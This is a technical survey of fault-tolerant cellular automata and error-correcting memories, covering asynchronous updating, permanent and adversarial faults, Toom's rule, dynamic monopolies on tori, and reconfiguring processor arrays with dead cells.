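In synchronous updating, all cells switch together. Lake and Ro object that this gives all cells instant access to one clock, however far apart they are, and that the clock itself must be immune to noise. Gács also calls synchronous updating unrealistic for very large grids. The usual alternative is asynchronous updating, in which each cell has its own clock and changes state only when that clock ticks. Each clock ticks at random moments, independently of the others and once per unit of time on average.

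Losing the common clock can destroy information even without faults. Suppose each cell copies its left neighbour. With a common clock, the whole row shifts one place to the right and nothing is lost. Without one, neighbouring cells can update at different times. Take three neighbouring cells in states a, b and c. If the middle cell updates first, it becomes a, so the right cell then copies a and b is lost.

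Even a rule that only has to remember one bit can fail without a common clock. In the squeezing code called T, the OR and AND steps both read the cell itself and its eastern and southern neighbours. T is provably a robust memory when the cells share a clock. Without one, each cell picks OR or AND at random whenever it updates. If the three cells it reads disagree, OR gives 1 and AND gives 0, so the new state is random. The edge of an island becomes a random mixture of 0s and 1s, so more cells read neighbours that disagree, and the disorder spreads across the grid.

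Lake and Ro also simulated imperfect clocks, where each cell updates at each step with probability α. Without other faults, T removes islands if α is above about 0.385. Three other squeezing codes, R, F and M, work in simulation without a common clock, but they tolerate little noise. R keeps its bit until noise overwrites about 3% of updates, compared with 15% when it has a clock. The limits for F and M are about 1.1% and 0.3%.

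### Waiting for the neighbours

If cells have no faults, they can carry out any synchronous computation exactly without a common clock. Gács describes a scheme he calls "marching soldiers". Each cell stores its current state, its previous state and the number of updates it has made. When its clock ticks, it does the following:

1. If either neighbour has made fewer updates, the cell does nothing.
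2. Otherwise, it reads the current state of any neighbour that has made equally many updates, and the previous state of any neighbour that is one update ahead.
3. It applies the rule to these states, saves its own old state as the previous one, and adds 1 to its count.

The counts of two neighbours never differ by more than one, so counting modulo 3 is enough to show which cell is ahead. In the copying example, the middle cell is one update ahead, so the right cell reads the middle cell's previous state, b. The middle cell cannot update again until both its neighbours have caught up. Every cell goes through the same sequence of states as it would with a common clock, and the random ticks affect only the delays.

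Faults break this guarantee. If a fault changes a cell's count, its neighbours may wait for it unnecessarily or read the wrong one of its two stored states.

### Random update times with faults

Gács proved that a line of cells can store a bit forever even if the cells have faults and update at random moments. Probabilists had also stated the positive rates conjecture for such systems, so this proof completed its refutation. His bounds for storing many symbols and for running computations also carry over from the synchronous case.

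The proof first makes the random update times more regular. A cell can count many ticks of its random clock before each real update, so the total wait is rarely far from its average. For example, if 100 ticks take three quarters of a time unit on average, only about one wait in a thousand is shorter than half a unit or longer than a whole one. The rest of the construction must then work for cells whose waits vary by up to a factor of two. This variation mainly complicates the repair of the cells' age counters and the communication between colonies.

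With random update times, the adversary can make only one small, permanent change to each transition rate, so it cannot respond to what has happened or save its faults for a vulnerable moment. The theorem for cells with regularised waits is stronger because it lets the adversary choose any waits between half a unit and one unit. The adversary can also make cells break the rule or these limits, as long as each violation has probability at most ε regardless of what happened before.

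In two dimensions, Lawrence Gray proved in 1999 that Toom's rule remains stable under weak noise when its cells update at random times. A cell changes only when both its northern and eastern neighbours disagree with it, so the same neighbour states can never allow both a change from 0 to 1 and a change from 1 to 0. Chakraborty and Lee explain that Gray's theorem relies on this property, which the squeezing codes lack. For example, a cell under the R code may have a 1 to its east and a 0 to its north. An OR update, which reads the cell's row, then makes it 1, while an AND update, which reads its column, makes it 0.

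### A proof for the R code

Chakraborty and Lee proved that the R code nevertheless preserves a bit without a common clock, even under noise that favours one value. They compare it with a simpler, synchronous rule that acts on large blocks of cells:

1. Divide the plane into blocks H cells high and about H log H cells wide, and divide time into periods whose length is also proportional to H log H. When protecting 0s, count a block as wrong if it contains even a single 1.
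2. Let a block become correct if a long enough stretch of blocks directly above it is correct, or a stretch directly below it. This block rule is an eroder, because every island of wrong blocks loses its top and bottom rows in each period, however far it spreads sideways.
3. Show that the real cells clear a block whenever the block rule would, with rare exceptions.
4. Treat the exceptions as faults in the block rule and apply Toom's stability theorem.

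The third step depends on what happens to a row of 1s just below a row of 0s. Any AND update in the lower row gives 0, because the cell above is 0. An OR update can turn a 0 back into a 1, but only if one of its horizontal neighbours is 1. The 1s therefore survive no better than the infection in the contact process, a standard model in which each infected site recovers at rate 1 and infects each neighbour at rate μ. Here μ is the rate of OR updates divided by the rate of AND updates. On a line, the infection dies out if μ is below about 1.649. In the R code both kinds of update are equally frequent, so μ is 1 and the 1s in the row disappear exponentially fast. The next row down then has 0s above it, and the same process repeats there.

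Meanwhile, 1s can also enter from the sides of the block. They are very unlikely to exceed a certain speed, and the blocks are wider than they are high to leave room for them.

An exception occurs if the rows take too long to clear or if any fault hits the block's surroundings during the period. Choosing a large H makes the first kind rare. With H fixed, a low enough fault rate makes the second kind rare too. One fault can affect neighbouring blocks, so exceptions are not independent, but each depends only on a limited region of space and time. The probability that n given blocks all have exceptions is therefore at most qⁿ for some small q, which is sufficient for Toom's theorem.

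The same argument with 0 and 1 exchanged shows that the code protects both values when μ is between about 0.61 and 1.65. Chakraborty and Lee also designed a two-dimensional memory, the cross-gated process, that works for every ratio of its two update rates.

A third dimension makes the R code worse. The exposed surface of an island becomes a plane, where OR updates spread 1s in two directions. Each wrong neighbour contributes at least 1/2 to the rate of infection, which exceeds the critical rate of about 0.41 found in simulations of a plane. The 1s on an exposed surface can persist forever, so the code loses its bit even under very weak noise. The three-dimensional version preserves the bit if the cells share a common clock.

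### The power to erase

Reversible computers, whose past can be computed from their present, are attractive because they could in principle run with almost no heat. Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature, and Charles Bennett, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed that any computation can in principle run reversibly, which avoids erasing bits. However, a reversible machine has no way to get rid of noise. Taati proved that a reversible automaton under noise loses its initial configuration very quickly.

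The argument is simplest for a finite computer with N two-state cells. Entropy measures, in bits, our uncertainty about the computer's configuration. It is 0 if we know the configuration exactly and N if every cell is an independent fair coin toss. The shortfall D is N minus the entropy. When D reaches 0, the configuration holds no information about the past.

- A reversible step only rearranges the possible configurations, so it leaves D unchanged.
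- Noise that flips each cell with probability ε has the same effect as replacing each cell by a fair coin toss with probability 2ε. This reduces D to at most (1 − 2ε)D.

After t steps, D is therefore at most (1 − 2ε)ᵗN. For a million cells and ε = 0.001, it falls below a hundredth of a bit after about 9,200 steps. By then, the probability of any event differs by at most 6 percentage points from what it would be if every cell were set by a coin toss. A billion cells take only about 3,500 more steps.

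On an infinite grid, entropy can also leave a region through its boundary. For a d-dimensional cube with n cells along each edge, this leakage is at most proportional to nᵈ⁻¹ per step, while noise acts on all nᵈ cells. After a time proportional to log n, the shortfall is at most of order nᵈ⁻¹. To show that it goes on to vanish, Taati considers a much larger cube that contains many copies of the first, too far apart to have influenced one another. The large cube's shortfall is also limited by the size of its boundary, and the copies have to share it, so each copy's share is tiny. The distance between the cube's distribution and pure noise is then at most

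α e^(−βt) n^((d−1)/2)

for all t above a multiple of log n, where α and β are positive constants. An input spread over n cells is thus lost before any single cell could receive signals from all of it. The theorem also covers surjective rules, where every configuration has at least one predecessor but may have several.

Error correction therefore has to discard information. For example, a majority vote gives the same result for 000 and 010, which removes the record of where the fault was. At ε = 0.001, noise adds about 0.0114 bits of entropy per step to a cell whose state was certain, or about 11,400 bits per step for a million such cells. A memory that keeps errors rare has to remove entropy at about the same rate.

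Reversible circuits can avoid this for a while if they start with enough spare copies. Taati describes a construction by Aharonov, Ben-Or, Impagliazzo and Nisan that supplies 3ᵈ copies of every input bit for a computation of d steps and uses up two thirds of the remaining copies at each step. A 40-step computation requires about 10¹⁹ copies per bit. A cellular automaton can't do this, because if each cell on a plane reads the 3 by 3 block around it, signals from only 6,561 cells can reach a given cell in 40 steps.

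Taati leaves open how much irreversibility a given noise rate requires. The theorem also does not cover reversible machines that work on a small part of their data at a time, such as Turing machines, if the rest of the data is almost free of noise.

### Heat and room

Discarding information produces heat throughout the grid, and Gács argues that this makes it impossible to build a three-dimensional fault-tolerant automaton of arbitrary size. On average, each cell performs an irreversible correction once in a constant number of steps, so it gives off heat at a steady rate and needs its own path for that heat to leave the grid.

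Take a cube with L cells along each edge, each giving off q watts. The total heat is qL³, but the surface has only 6L² cell faces. Each face must therefore pass

qL³ / 6L² = qL/6

watts. At L = 60 this is 10q, and at L = 6,000 it is 1,000q. If a face can pass at most f watts, L cannot exceed 6f/q. Cooling channels inside the cube do not remove this limit, because whatever carries the heat still has to leave through the surface. If the heat stays inside instead, the temperature rises, and thermal noise causes more faults.

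The limit on the cube's width depends on how much heat each update produces. Suppose the cells are a micrometre apart and update a billion times per second, and the surface can shed 100 watts per square centimetre, or 10⁻⁶ watts per exposed cell face. If each update uses 10⁻¹⁵ joules, the cube can be only 6 cells wide. If each cell instead discards 0.0114 bits per update at Landauer's minimum energy, the cube can be about 180 million cells wide, or 180 metres. Slower updates would produce less heat per second, but Gács points out that stored information decays all the time, so the cells would have more damage to repair at each update.

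Gács and Reif's three-dimensional computer can be long and thin, so the heat through each outer cell face grows more slowly with size than it would in a cube. If each cell produces q watts, a stack of N planes of m × m cells produces qNm² watts. The stack has about 4Nm cell faces along its sides, so each face must pass qm/4 watts. For planes of 50 × 50 cells, that is 12.5q watts, regardless of the number of planes. Longer computations need larger planes, so the heat per face still has no upper limit, but at this size, making the computation ten times as long adds about 2% to it.

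This problem does not arise in one or two dimensions. Every cell in a flat sheet has two faces open to the surrounding space, so each face passes q/2 watts whatever the size of the sheet. A cell in a line has four such faces. Toom's rule and the R code both fit on a sheet, but on their own they only store a bit. Gács's designs use hierarchies of colonies to perform general computation without the third dimension, and he reports that versions without a common clock exist for both the sheet and the line.

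## What happens when corrupted cells never recover?

Toom's stability theorem and Gács's constructions assume that a corrupted cell follows the rule again at the next step, which a permanently faulty cell does not do. Gács calls this assumption essential.

Toom's proof traces a wrong cell back to the faults that caused it and bounds the probability of error by summing over the possible sets of faults. A given set of n transient faults occurs with probability at most εⁿ, so larger sets are less likely. But one permanently faulty cell can produce all n faults, and this has probability β, the rate of permanent faults, however large n is. Larger sets are then no longer less likely, so the sum does not stay small.

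This problem arises only when there is no limit on how long a fault can last. *Memory in Media with Manufacturing Faults* (McCann, 2007) proved that an automaton that tolerates one-step faults at low enough rates also tolerates faults of any fixed length, though perhaps only at much lower rates. For example, one-step faults at a rate of 1/1,000 hit the same cell ten times in a row with probability 10⁻³⁰, so the tolerable rate for ten-step faults may have to be that small. This rate shrinks to zero as the duration grows.

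Computation also can't stay reliable indefinitely if new permanent faults keep occurring. If each healthy cell failed permanently with probability one in a million per step, 63% of all cells would be lost after a million steps and nearly all of them after ten million. McCann therefore allows permanent faults only at manufacture, and adds transient faults at rate α.

### A stuck corner under Toom's rule

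Suppose all cells should be 0, but the adversary holds one cell at 1 forever. Any rectangle of 1s with the stuck cell as its north-east corner then survives. Toom's rule would normally start eroding the rectangle at that corner, the only cell with 0s to both its north and east, but the adversary keeps it at 1. The remaining cells on the northern edge each have a 1 to their east, and those on the eastern edge each have a 1 to their north, so with their own 1 they have two votes out of three.

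The rectangle can also grow. Here X is the stuck cell, dots are 0s, and a transient fault strikes just west of the top row at time 1:

```
time 0       time 1       time 2       time 3
. . 1 1 X    . 1 1 1 X    . 1 1 1 X    . 1 1 1 X
. . 1 1 1    . . 1 1 1    . 1 1 1 1    . 1 1 1 1
. . 1 1 1    . . 1 1 1    . . 1 1 1    . 1 1 1 1
. . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .
```

The new 1 persists because it has a 1 to its east. The cell below it then has 1s to its north and east, so the error spreads south until it fills the column. A fault lower on the western side fills only the part of the column below it. A fault just south of the rectangle spreads west along the bottom in the same way.

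A persistent row can form even if there is no rectangle at the start. If a fault hits the cell just west of a stuck cell, the two form a row that persists, and later faults lengthen it. With both fault rates at 1/1,000, the nearest stuck cell to the east of a given cell is on average 1,000 cells away, and its row grows by one cell about every 1,000 steps. The row reaches the given cell within about a million steps on average. In simulations, transient faults alone at this rate leave the bit intact.

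The adversary must never write a 0 into this row, because everything west of that 0 would unravel. McCann's argument uses the adversary's freedom not to cause a fault, and he notes that negative results without an adversary have been very hard to prove.

Toom's rule fails in this way only when transient faults also occur. If a few cells are stuck at 1 and no other faults occur, a healthy cell goes wrong only when its northern and eastern neighbours are both wrong. At β = 1/1,000, this happens to about one healthy cell in a million.

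Other rules fail under permanent faults alone. McCann shifts Toom's three voters one cell north and one cell east, so the pattern slides one cell south-west at every step. This version withstands transient faults as well as the original does, but a 2 by 2 block of stuck cells leaves a trail of errors down its diagonal, and on an infinite plane every cell lies in the path of some such block. If each cell instead keeps its own state, the memory survives permanent faults at any rate below ½, but transient faults eventually destroy it.

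### Why no monotone rule on the square grid survives both

McCann proved that no monotone two-state rule on the square grid can preserve a bit when permanent and transient faults both occur, however low their rates. The proof finds a line through each cell with a wedge of neighbours on either side, where there is one value that either wedge can force on the cell by itself. Under Toom's rule, the line runs from south-west to north-east, with the cell and its northern neighbour in one wedge and the cell and its eastern neighbour in the other.

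Suppose the value that both wedges can force is 1 and all cells should be 0:

1. Draw a broad, straight bridge of 1s along the line. A cell in either half of the bridge has a wedge of neighbours on the side facing the other half. Those neighbours lie inside the bridge and keep the cell at 1.
2. The bridge could erode only from its ends, so place a disc of permanently faulty cells at each end as a pier.
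3. On an infinite grid, a suitable pair of piers exists with probability 1 at equal distances on either side of any given cell.
4. Sooner or later, all the cells between the piers suffer transient faults in the same step. This completes the bridge, and the given cell stays wrong forever.

McCann and Pippenger call such structures "pier-supported bridges". Toom's rule needs only the north-eastern pier, and a single stuck cell is enough for it.

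The theorem also covers the R code with a common clock and every monotone memory that Pajouheshgar and colleagues found by training, but it rules out only memory that lasts forever. For a rule that reads adjacent cells, each pier in the proof has 29 cells. At β = 1/1,000, a given pair of piers exists with probability 10⁻¹⁷⁴, so the bridge would be about 10¹⁷⁵ cells long, and all of it would have to fail at once. Toom's rule fails far sooner because its rows can grow one cell at a time. The proof does not show how quickly other rules fail.

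On a line, even non-monotone rules with many states fail when some cells are permanently faulty. These cells cut the line into finite stretches, and no information can pass between stretches if each faulty block is as wide as the rule's neighbourhood. Each stretch then loses all information about its initial state, as every finite noisy automaton does. This also applies to Gács's one-dimensional automaton.

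### Moving information past the stuck cells

Adding a dimension solves the problem of cells that never recover. McCann stacks infinitely many copies of the plane and lets each cell read the plane above it. Under Toom's rule, each cell then takes the majority value among the cell directly above it and that cell's northern and eastern neighbours.

The state of a cell at time t now depends on the plane above at time t − 1, the next plane up at time t − 2, and so on. Each cell in the stack can affect that state at only one moment, so it doesn't matter whether the cell is also faulty at other times. The two kinds of fault together therefore have the same effect as transient faults in the original plane at the combined rate α + β − αβ.

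For example, a stuck 2 by 2 block causes three errors in the plane below it, one in the plane below that, and none further down. The stuck cells stay wrong, but the information moves past them.

A finite stack that wraps around is less secure because information returns to the same stuck cells. If the cells at one position are stuck in all planes of a ten-plane stack, they act like a single stuck cell under the ordinary rule. At β = 1/1,000, a given position has this defect with probability 10⁻³⁰.

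The method works for any automaton that tolerates transient faults, with any number of states. Applying it to Gács's one-dimensional automaton gives a two-dimensional automaton that performs arbitrary computations despite both transient and permanent faults. This design avoids the heat problem of three dimensions, but its rule is at least as complex as Gács's. The result does not contradict the theorem about the square grid, because Gács's rule is neither monotone nor limited to two states.

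### Fault rates close to one half

Information also never returns to the same cell in a tree where each cell reads only its d children, which lie one step further from the root. A cell's state depends on its children one step earlier, its grandchildren two steps earlier, and so on, so each of these cells again affects that state at only one moment. Pippenger and McCann used such trees to build memories that tolerate fault rates close to ½.

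Let the combined fault rate be ½ − ξ for some small ξ, and let each cell take the majority of its children. Pippenger and McCann prove that the probability of error never exceeds ½ − ξ/2 if

d ≥ (2/ξ²) ln(2/ξ).

For ξ = 0.1, the fault rate is 40% and the bound on d is 599.1. A majority vote without ties needs an odd number of children, so take d = 601. The induction shows that the probability of error stays below 45%:

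1. At the start, no cell is wrong.
2. Suppose each cell is wrong with probability at most 0.45 at time t. A cell can be wrong at time t + 1 only if it is faulty itself, which has probability 0.4, or if more than half its children were wrong.
3. The children have no descendants in common, so their errors are independent. Any particular pattern in which at least half of them are wrong has probability at most (0.45 × 0.55)^(d/2).
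4. There are at most 2ᵈ such patterns, so the vote fails with probability at most (4 × 0.45 × 0.55)^(d/2) = 0.99^(d/2), which is about 0.049.
5. The total is at most 0.4 + 0.049 = 0.449, so the bound of 0.45 also holds at time t + 1.

The estimate in step 4 overstates how often the vote fails. With 601 children and an error rate of 45%, the vote fails only about 0.7% of the time, so fewer children would be enough. A single cell is only guaranteed to be right 55% of the time, so an observer has to poll many cells from separate branches to read the bit with confidence.

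The result extends to trees in which every cell votes with all its neighbours, including its parent. Because the rule is monotone, the proof can treat the parent as always wrong and apply the same induction to the children. For ξ = 0.1, this raises the sufficient number of neighbours to 741. In tilings of the hyperbolic plane, the proof ignores up to five neighbours per cell to leave a tree, and 1,861 neighbours are enough. In each case, the sufficient number grows in proportion to (1/ξ²) log(1/ξ).

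No two-state automaton on any grid can compute reliably with fewer than 1/(4ξ²) neighbours per cell, or 25 for ξ = 0.1, even if all faults are transient and random. This follows from the information bound for noisy circuits. Each noisy update passes on at most a fraction 4ξ² of the information it receives from each neighbour, so with d neighbours the information dies away if 4ξ²d is less than 1. Pippenger and McCann left open whether the logarithmic factor between the two bounds is necessary, and whether any automaton in Euclidean space, of any dimension, can tolerate fault rates approaching ½.

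At low fault rates, far fewer neighbours are enough. McCann and Pippenger determined exactly which regular tilings work when each cell takes a majority vote among its neighbours, adding its own vote if their number is even:

| Shape of the tiles | Neighbours needed for transient faults | Neighbours needed for both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 7 | 9 |
| Squares | 5 | 7 |
| Pentagons or larger polygons | 5 | 5 |

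All the tilings that work are hyperbolic, so the number of cells within n steps of a cell grows exponentially with n. Ordinary space has room for only about n³ cells of fixed size within a distance proportional to n. A large machine of this kind would therefore need long wires, as von Neumann's circuits do.

McCann also built finite memories from expanders, sparse networks whose connections spread widely. Each cell takes a majority vote of 817 inputs. If at most 1/64 of all cells are wrong, the next vote leaves at most 1/512 wrong. New faults can then affect another 7/512 of the cells without pushing the total above 1/64. The argument depends only on the number of faults in each step, so the same cells can fail every time. At a combined fault rate of at most 1/512, a memory of 10,000 cells lasts at least 10³² steps, except with probability 10⁻³².

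### Can a hierarchy work around dead cells?

McCann's theorem does not rule out other non-monotone rules on the square grid. McCann expected that extending the theorem to these rules would require very different arguments, because the greedy adversary may no longer be the strongest. The sheet built from Gács's automaton shows that some non-monotone rule succeeds, but nobody has proved that a simple one does.

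Gács expected in 1989 that many of the techniques for transient faults would carry over to permanent ones. A rough calculation supports this for colonies in two dimensions. Suppose a colony of 100 by 100 cells can work with one stuck cell but not with two. It contains about 5 × 10⁷ pairs of cells, so if β is the rate of stuck cells, the rate of permanently faulty colonies is about 5 × 10⁷ β². This is lower than β if β is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the rate then falls further at each higher level.

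The difficulty is making the colony work with even one stuck cell. Gács's two-dimensional automaton and the quantum automaton of Dünnweber and colleagues both use Toom's rule to repair the structure of their colonies. An adversary who permanently controls a cell can make it show a false address and a false clock that advances normally. Such a cell can support a growing region of false addresses, just as a stuck 1 supports a growing rectangle. The threshold theorem of Dünnweber and colleagues does not cover a cell that fails at every step, because it assumes a bound on the noise at each place and time.

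Strikis, Benjamin and Brown (2021), in *Quantum computing is scalable on a planar array of qubits with fabrication defects*, proved that a flat array of qubits can run arbitrarily long computations even if a small fixed fraction of its components never work. They enclose each cluster of broken components in a ring of working ones and combine measurements around the ring to detect errors that end inside it. This requires two kinds of check that the hardware cannot measure at the same time, so it alternates between them. It switches less often around larger clusters, where more measurements can go wrong. But ordinary software outside the array interprets the results, and the measurement schedule depends on where the defects are. The cells of a cellular automaton would have to interpret the results and set the schedule themselves.

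Some experimental evidence suggests that cells can learn to tolerate dead neighbours. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), researchers trained cells whose rule is a small circuit of logic gates to generate a pattern. The cells maintained the pattern even when the researchers permanently disabled a large portion of them, with a gradual decline instead of a collapse. However, disabling a cell is a milder fault than giving an adversary control of it, because an adversary can choose the cell's state to mislead its neighbours.

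## What happens when the adversary chooses where to strike?

An adversary who chooses which cells to corrupt can make each corruption support the next, so the number of faults is a poor guide to the damage. On a torus of a million cells, Toom's rule withstands tens of thousands of random faults per step in simulation, but two well-placed corruptions per step can make every cell wrong.

### Two corruptions per step

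Suppose an m by m torus of cells runs Toom's rule, starting with every cell in state 0, and an adversary may rewrite any two cells at every step. The adversary uses one corruption to hold a chosen corner cell at 1. This stops a rectangle of 1s to the south-west of the corner from eroding, as a permanently stuck cell would. The adversary uses the other corruption to add a 1 alternately to the western end of the corner's row of 1s and to the southern end of its column of 1s.

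These added cells need no further help. Each one in the row has a 1 to its east, and each one in the column has a 1 to its north. Any other cell turns to 1 one step after its northern and eastern neighbours have both done so. On a torus of 4 by 4 cells, with the held corner at the top right, the cells turn to 1 at these times:

```
5 3 1 0
6 4 3 2
7 6 5 4
9 8 7 6
```

The adversary writes the top row and the right-hand column itself. Every other entry is one more than the larger of the entries above it and to its right. A cell i places west and j places south of the corner turns at time

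max(2i + j − 1, i + 2j).

The last cell has i = j = m − 1, so the whole torus is wrong after 3(m − 1) steps. For m = 1,000 that is 2,997 steps, or about 6,000 corruptions if the adversary keeps corrupting cells until then.

The adversary can stop sooner, after 3,996 corruptions, because the completed row and column close on themselves around the torus and persist without further corruption. If it finishes the row before it starts on the column, the takeover lasts just as long but needs only 3m − 2 corruptions, or 2,998. No attack with fewer than 1,000 corruptions can turn every cell, because it would leave at least one row untouched, and in that row each cell and its eastern neighbour always supply two correct votes out of three.

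An adversary that corrupts one cell per step does no lasting harm. On an otherwise correct torus, two correct neighbours outvote the wrong cell, and it cannot make any other cell wrong. The next step corrects it, so the only wrong cell is the one the adversary has just corrupted.

Random faults need to be far more numerous than an adversary's to defeat Toom's rule. Swart and colleagues proved that the rule tolerates a fault rate of 1/12,000 on an infinite plane, which corresponds to about 83 faults per step on a million cells. The limit in their simulations was 5.3%, or 53,000 faults per step. At that rate, about 159 million random faults would occur in the time the adversary needs for its attack. Random faults could also reproduce the attack itself, but 2,998 particular updates would have to fail, which has probability 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ at a fault rate of 5%.

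Placement matters just as much if the adversary strikes only once. A solid 300-by-300 square of wrong cells contains 90,000 errors, and Toom's rule removes them all within 599 steps. One complete row and one complete column contain only 1,999 errors, but neither erodes. The errors spread from where the row and column cross, and cover the whole torus after 1,997 steps.

None of this contradicts the theorem that Toom's rule survives adversarial faults. In Pippenger and McCann's model, the adversary chooses what to write but can write only at randomly selected locations.

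### The smallest sets that take over a torus

A dynamic monopoly, or dynamo, is a set of wrong cells from which a voting rule eventually makes the whole network wrong. Flocchini, Lodi and colleagues, in *Dynamic Monopolies in Tori*, looked for the smallest dynamos on a torus where each cell votes with its four nearest neighbours. The answer depends heavily on what a cell does when two neighbours are wrong and two are right. On a torus of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, their bounds give:

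| A correct cell turns wrong if | Smallest dynamo, corrupted cells held forever | Smallest dynamo, corrupted once, no wrong cell ever recovers |
|---|---|---|
| at least two neighbours are wrong | 999 | 1,998 or 1,999 |
| at least three neighbours are wrong | 333,334 to 334,334 | 500,001 to 500,168 |

If ties go to the adversary, it can make the whole torus wrong in 1,000 steps by holding all but one cell of a diagonal. The two diagonals beside it turn wrong at the next step, then the two beside those, and so on. Fewer cells are not enough. When a cell with at least two wrong neighbours turns wrong, the total perimeter of the wrong region doesn't grow. The perimeter of s held cells is at most 4s, and a rectangle of a by b cells has perimeter 2(a + b), so filling that rectangle takes at least (a + b)/2 held cells. Two neighbouring rows without errors keep each other correct, as do two such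 columns, so the adversary has to fill at least a rectangle of 999 by 999 cells, which takes at least 999 held cells.

If a cell needs three wrong neighbours, a closed loop of correct cells can never fall, because each of them has two correct neighbours in the loop. The cells outside a dynamo must therefore form a pattern without loops. Flocchini, Lodi and colleagues, in *Irreversible Dynamos in Tori*, turn this into a count:

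1. A torus of M cells has 2M pairs of neighbours.
2. If the dynamo has s cells, the other M − s cells form a pattern without loops, so at most M − s − 1 pairs lie entirely among them.
3. Every other pair includes a dynamo cell, and each dynamo cell belongs to four pairs, so there are at most 4s of these.
4. Hence 2M ≤ M − s − 1 + 4s, which gives s ≥ (M + 1)/3.

This second rule, under which a cell keeps its state in a tie, is the symmetric five-cell vote. It is also monotone, so holding every corrupted cell at the wrong value forever could only help the adversary. Over the course of a successful takeover, the adversary must therefore corrupt at least a third of the cells in the torus. That requires at least 333,334 corruptions, compared with 2,998 against Toom's rule.

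So the five-cell vote is worse than Toom's rule against one-sided random noise but better against this kind of attack, because the adversary can make only a limited number of corruptions and random noise has no such limit. But the five-cell vote doesn't repair even a 2 by 2 square of wrong cells, so an adversary can spoil any chosen part of the data with few corruptions, without taking over the rest.

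In higher dimensions, an adversary can make a majority vote fail by corrupting a smaller share of the cells. Jeger and Zehmakan (2018) report in *Dynamic Monopolies in Reversible Bootstrap Percolation* that the smallest dynamo, a set of wrong cells that eventually makes every cell wrong, contains about 1/(d + 1) of the cells on a d-dimensional torus. They prove that the share is about 2/(d + 2) if no wrong cell may recover along the way. In three dimensions, these shares are a quarter and two fifths.

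Some networks are far more fragile. *Dynamic Monopolies of Constant Size* (Berger, 2018) constructs arbitrarily large networks in which 18 nodes take over all the others under majority voting, so size alone does not make a network safe.

### Walls

Some attacks work against every rule. On a line where each cell reads only its nearest neighbours, an adversary who controls the same cell at every step can block or falsify all information passing between the two sides. If the rule reads cells up to distance r, the adversary needs r adjacent cells. On a ring, the adversary needs two such blocks to separate one part from the rest.

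On a two-dimensional grid where each cell reads its four nearest neighbours, a block of k by k cells receives information only through the 4k cells just outside its sides. An adversary can therefore isolate 10,000 cells by controlling 400. Under Toom's rule, cells read only from the north and east, so the adversary can stop information from entering the block by controlling the 2k cells along those two sides, or from leaving it by controlling the 2k cells along the other two.

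A d-dimensional cube of n cells has 2d faces with n^((d−1)/d) cells each, so its wall needs

2d · n^((d−1)/d)

cells. Two flat walls can also divide a whole torus. For a million cells, this takes 2 cells in one dimension, 2,000 in two and 20,000 in three. The number grows with the size of the torus, but as a share of all cells it shrinks toward zero in every dimension.

No rule can compute across a complete wall of corrupted cells. For example, if the wall divides the torus in half and each half holds a number, no rule can add the two. The adversary can also hide the wall from the cells it encloses by simulating a healthy grid with different data around them and copying that grid's states onto the wall. The enclosed cells then pass through exactly the states they would have in the simulated surroundings.

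But if each side of a wall already has its own copy of a stored bit, it can keep that copy and continue any computation that needs no data from the other side. A small enclosure also leaves most of the grid connected. In the example, the 400 cells leave 989,600 cells outside that can still work together.

If an adversary corrupts too few cells to form a wall, the damage it can do to a network's connections depends on the network's expansion. Expansion is the largest number α such that every set of at most half the nodes has at least α times as many neighbours outside it as members. On an m by m torus, α is of order 1/m, because a large block has few neighbours for its size.

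*The Effect of Faults on Network Expansion* (Bagchi, Bhargava and colleagues, 2004) proves that if an adversary removes f nodes from a network with n nodes and expansion α, some remaining part has at least n − 2f/α nodes and at least half the original expansion, provided 2f/α is at most n/4. The proof discards, one by one, the regions that have lost at least half of the neighbours guaranteed by the network's expansion. If the discarded regions contain s nodes in total, the adversary must have removed at least αs/2 of their neighbours, so s is at most 2f/α.

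On a torus, this means the adversary needs on the order of m faults to break up the connections, the same order as the wall requires. But the theorem concerns only what remains connected. Toom's rule fails on a torus of a million cells when the adversary controls two cells per step, a thousandth of the number it needs for a dividing wall.

### Arrays with dead processors

A damaged array can also run long computations with only a constant-factor slowdown if its faulty processors are dead and the work can be planned around them. Cole, Maggs and Sitaraman (1997) proved this in *Reconfiguring Arrays with Faults Part I* for an N by N array of processors in which an adversary places up to N^(1−ε) faults. For any fixed ε > 0 and large enough N, the damaged array can reproduce T steps of an intact one in on the order of T + N steps.

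This adversary is much weaker than the one that attacks Toom's rule. It chooses the faulty processors once, before the computation starts, and the designer knows where they are. A faulty processor neither computes nor sends messages, so it cannot pass errors to its neighbours.

The simplest version of the method works as follows:

1. Enclose each fault in a small square, called a core, and surround the core with a ring as wide as the core itself.
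2. If a ring runs into another core or ring, merge the cores into one larger core and try again.
3. When no conflicts remain, let the intact ring around each core do the work of the whole box. For a core of k by k processors, the box measures 3k by 3k.

Every processor in the ring does its own work, and those in a small square within the ring also do the work of the middle 2k by 2k cells of the box, with 16 cells assigned to each processor. This middle region overlaps the ring, so the ring computes some cells twice. The duplication limits the effect of the delay caused by the dead core. A message between the two regions may have to travel a distance proportional to k, but after each such delay, a chain of results passes through a number of ordinary steps proportional to k before the next one, so the average delay per step stays constant.

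A core can reach width k only if it contains at least ½ log₂ k + 1 faults. The simple version therefore works for fewer than ½ log₂ N faults, which means at most four when N = 1,000. To tolerate N^(1−ε) faults, Cole and colleagues use thinner rings and let damaged boxes lie inside the rings of larger ones.

For ε = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the formula N^(1−ε) gives about 500 faults, but the proof does not apply to arrays that small because its rings must be extremely thin compared with the cores. If an unspecified constant in the proof equals 1, even the first core around a single fault must be about 5 × 10⁶⁵ processors wide. The theorem describes how tolerance grows with size but does not provide a usable design.

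The exponent could not be much better. With cN faults, an adversary can disable about c/2 entire rows and c/2 columns, which cuts the array into about c²/4 pieces. One piece must then do the computation of all of them, so a constant slowdown is impossible if c grows with N.

Lines do worse. If f dead processors are evenly spaced along a line of N, the longest working piece has about N/f processors and needs at least f times as long to do the whole job. If faulty processors can still pass messages on, Cole and colleagues show that the line tolerates (log N)^k faults, for any constant k, with constant slowdown. Emulations that assign each processor a fixed share of the work cannot tolerate more faults at that slowdown.

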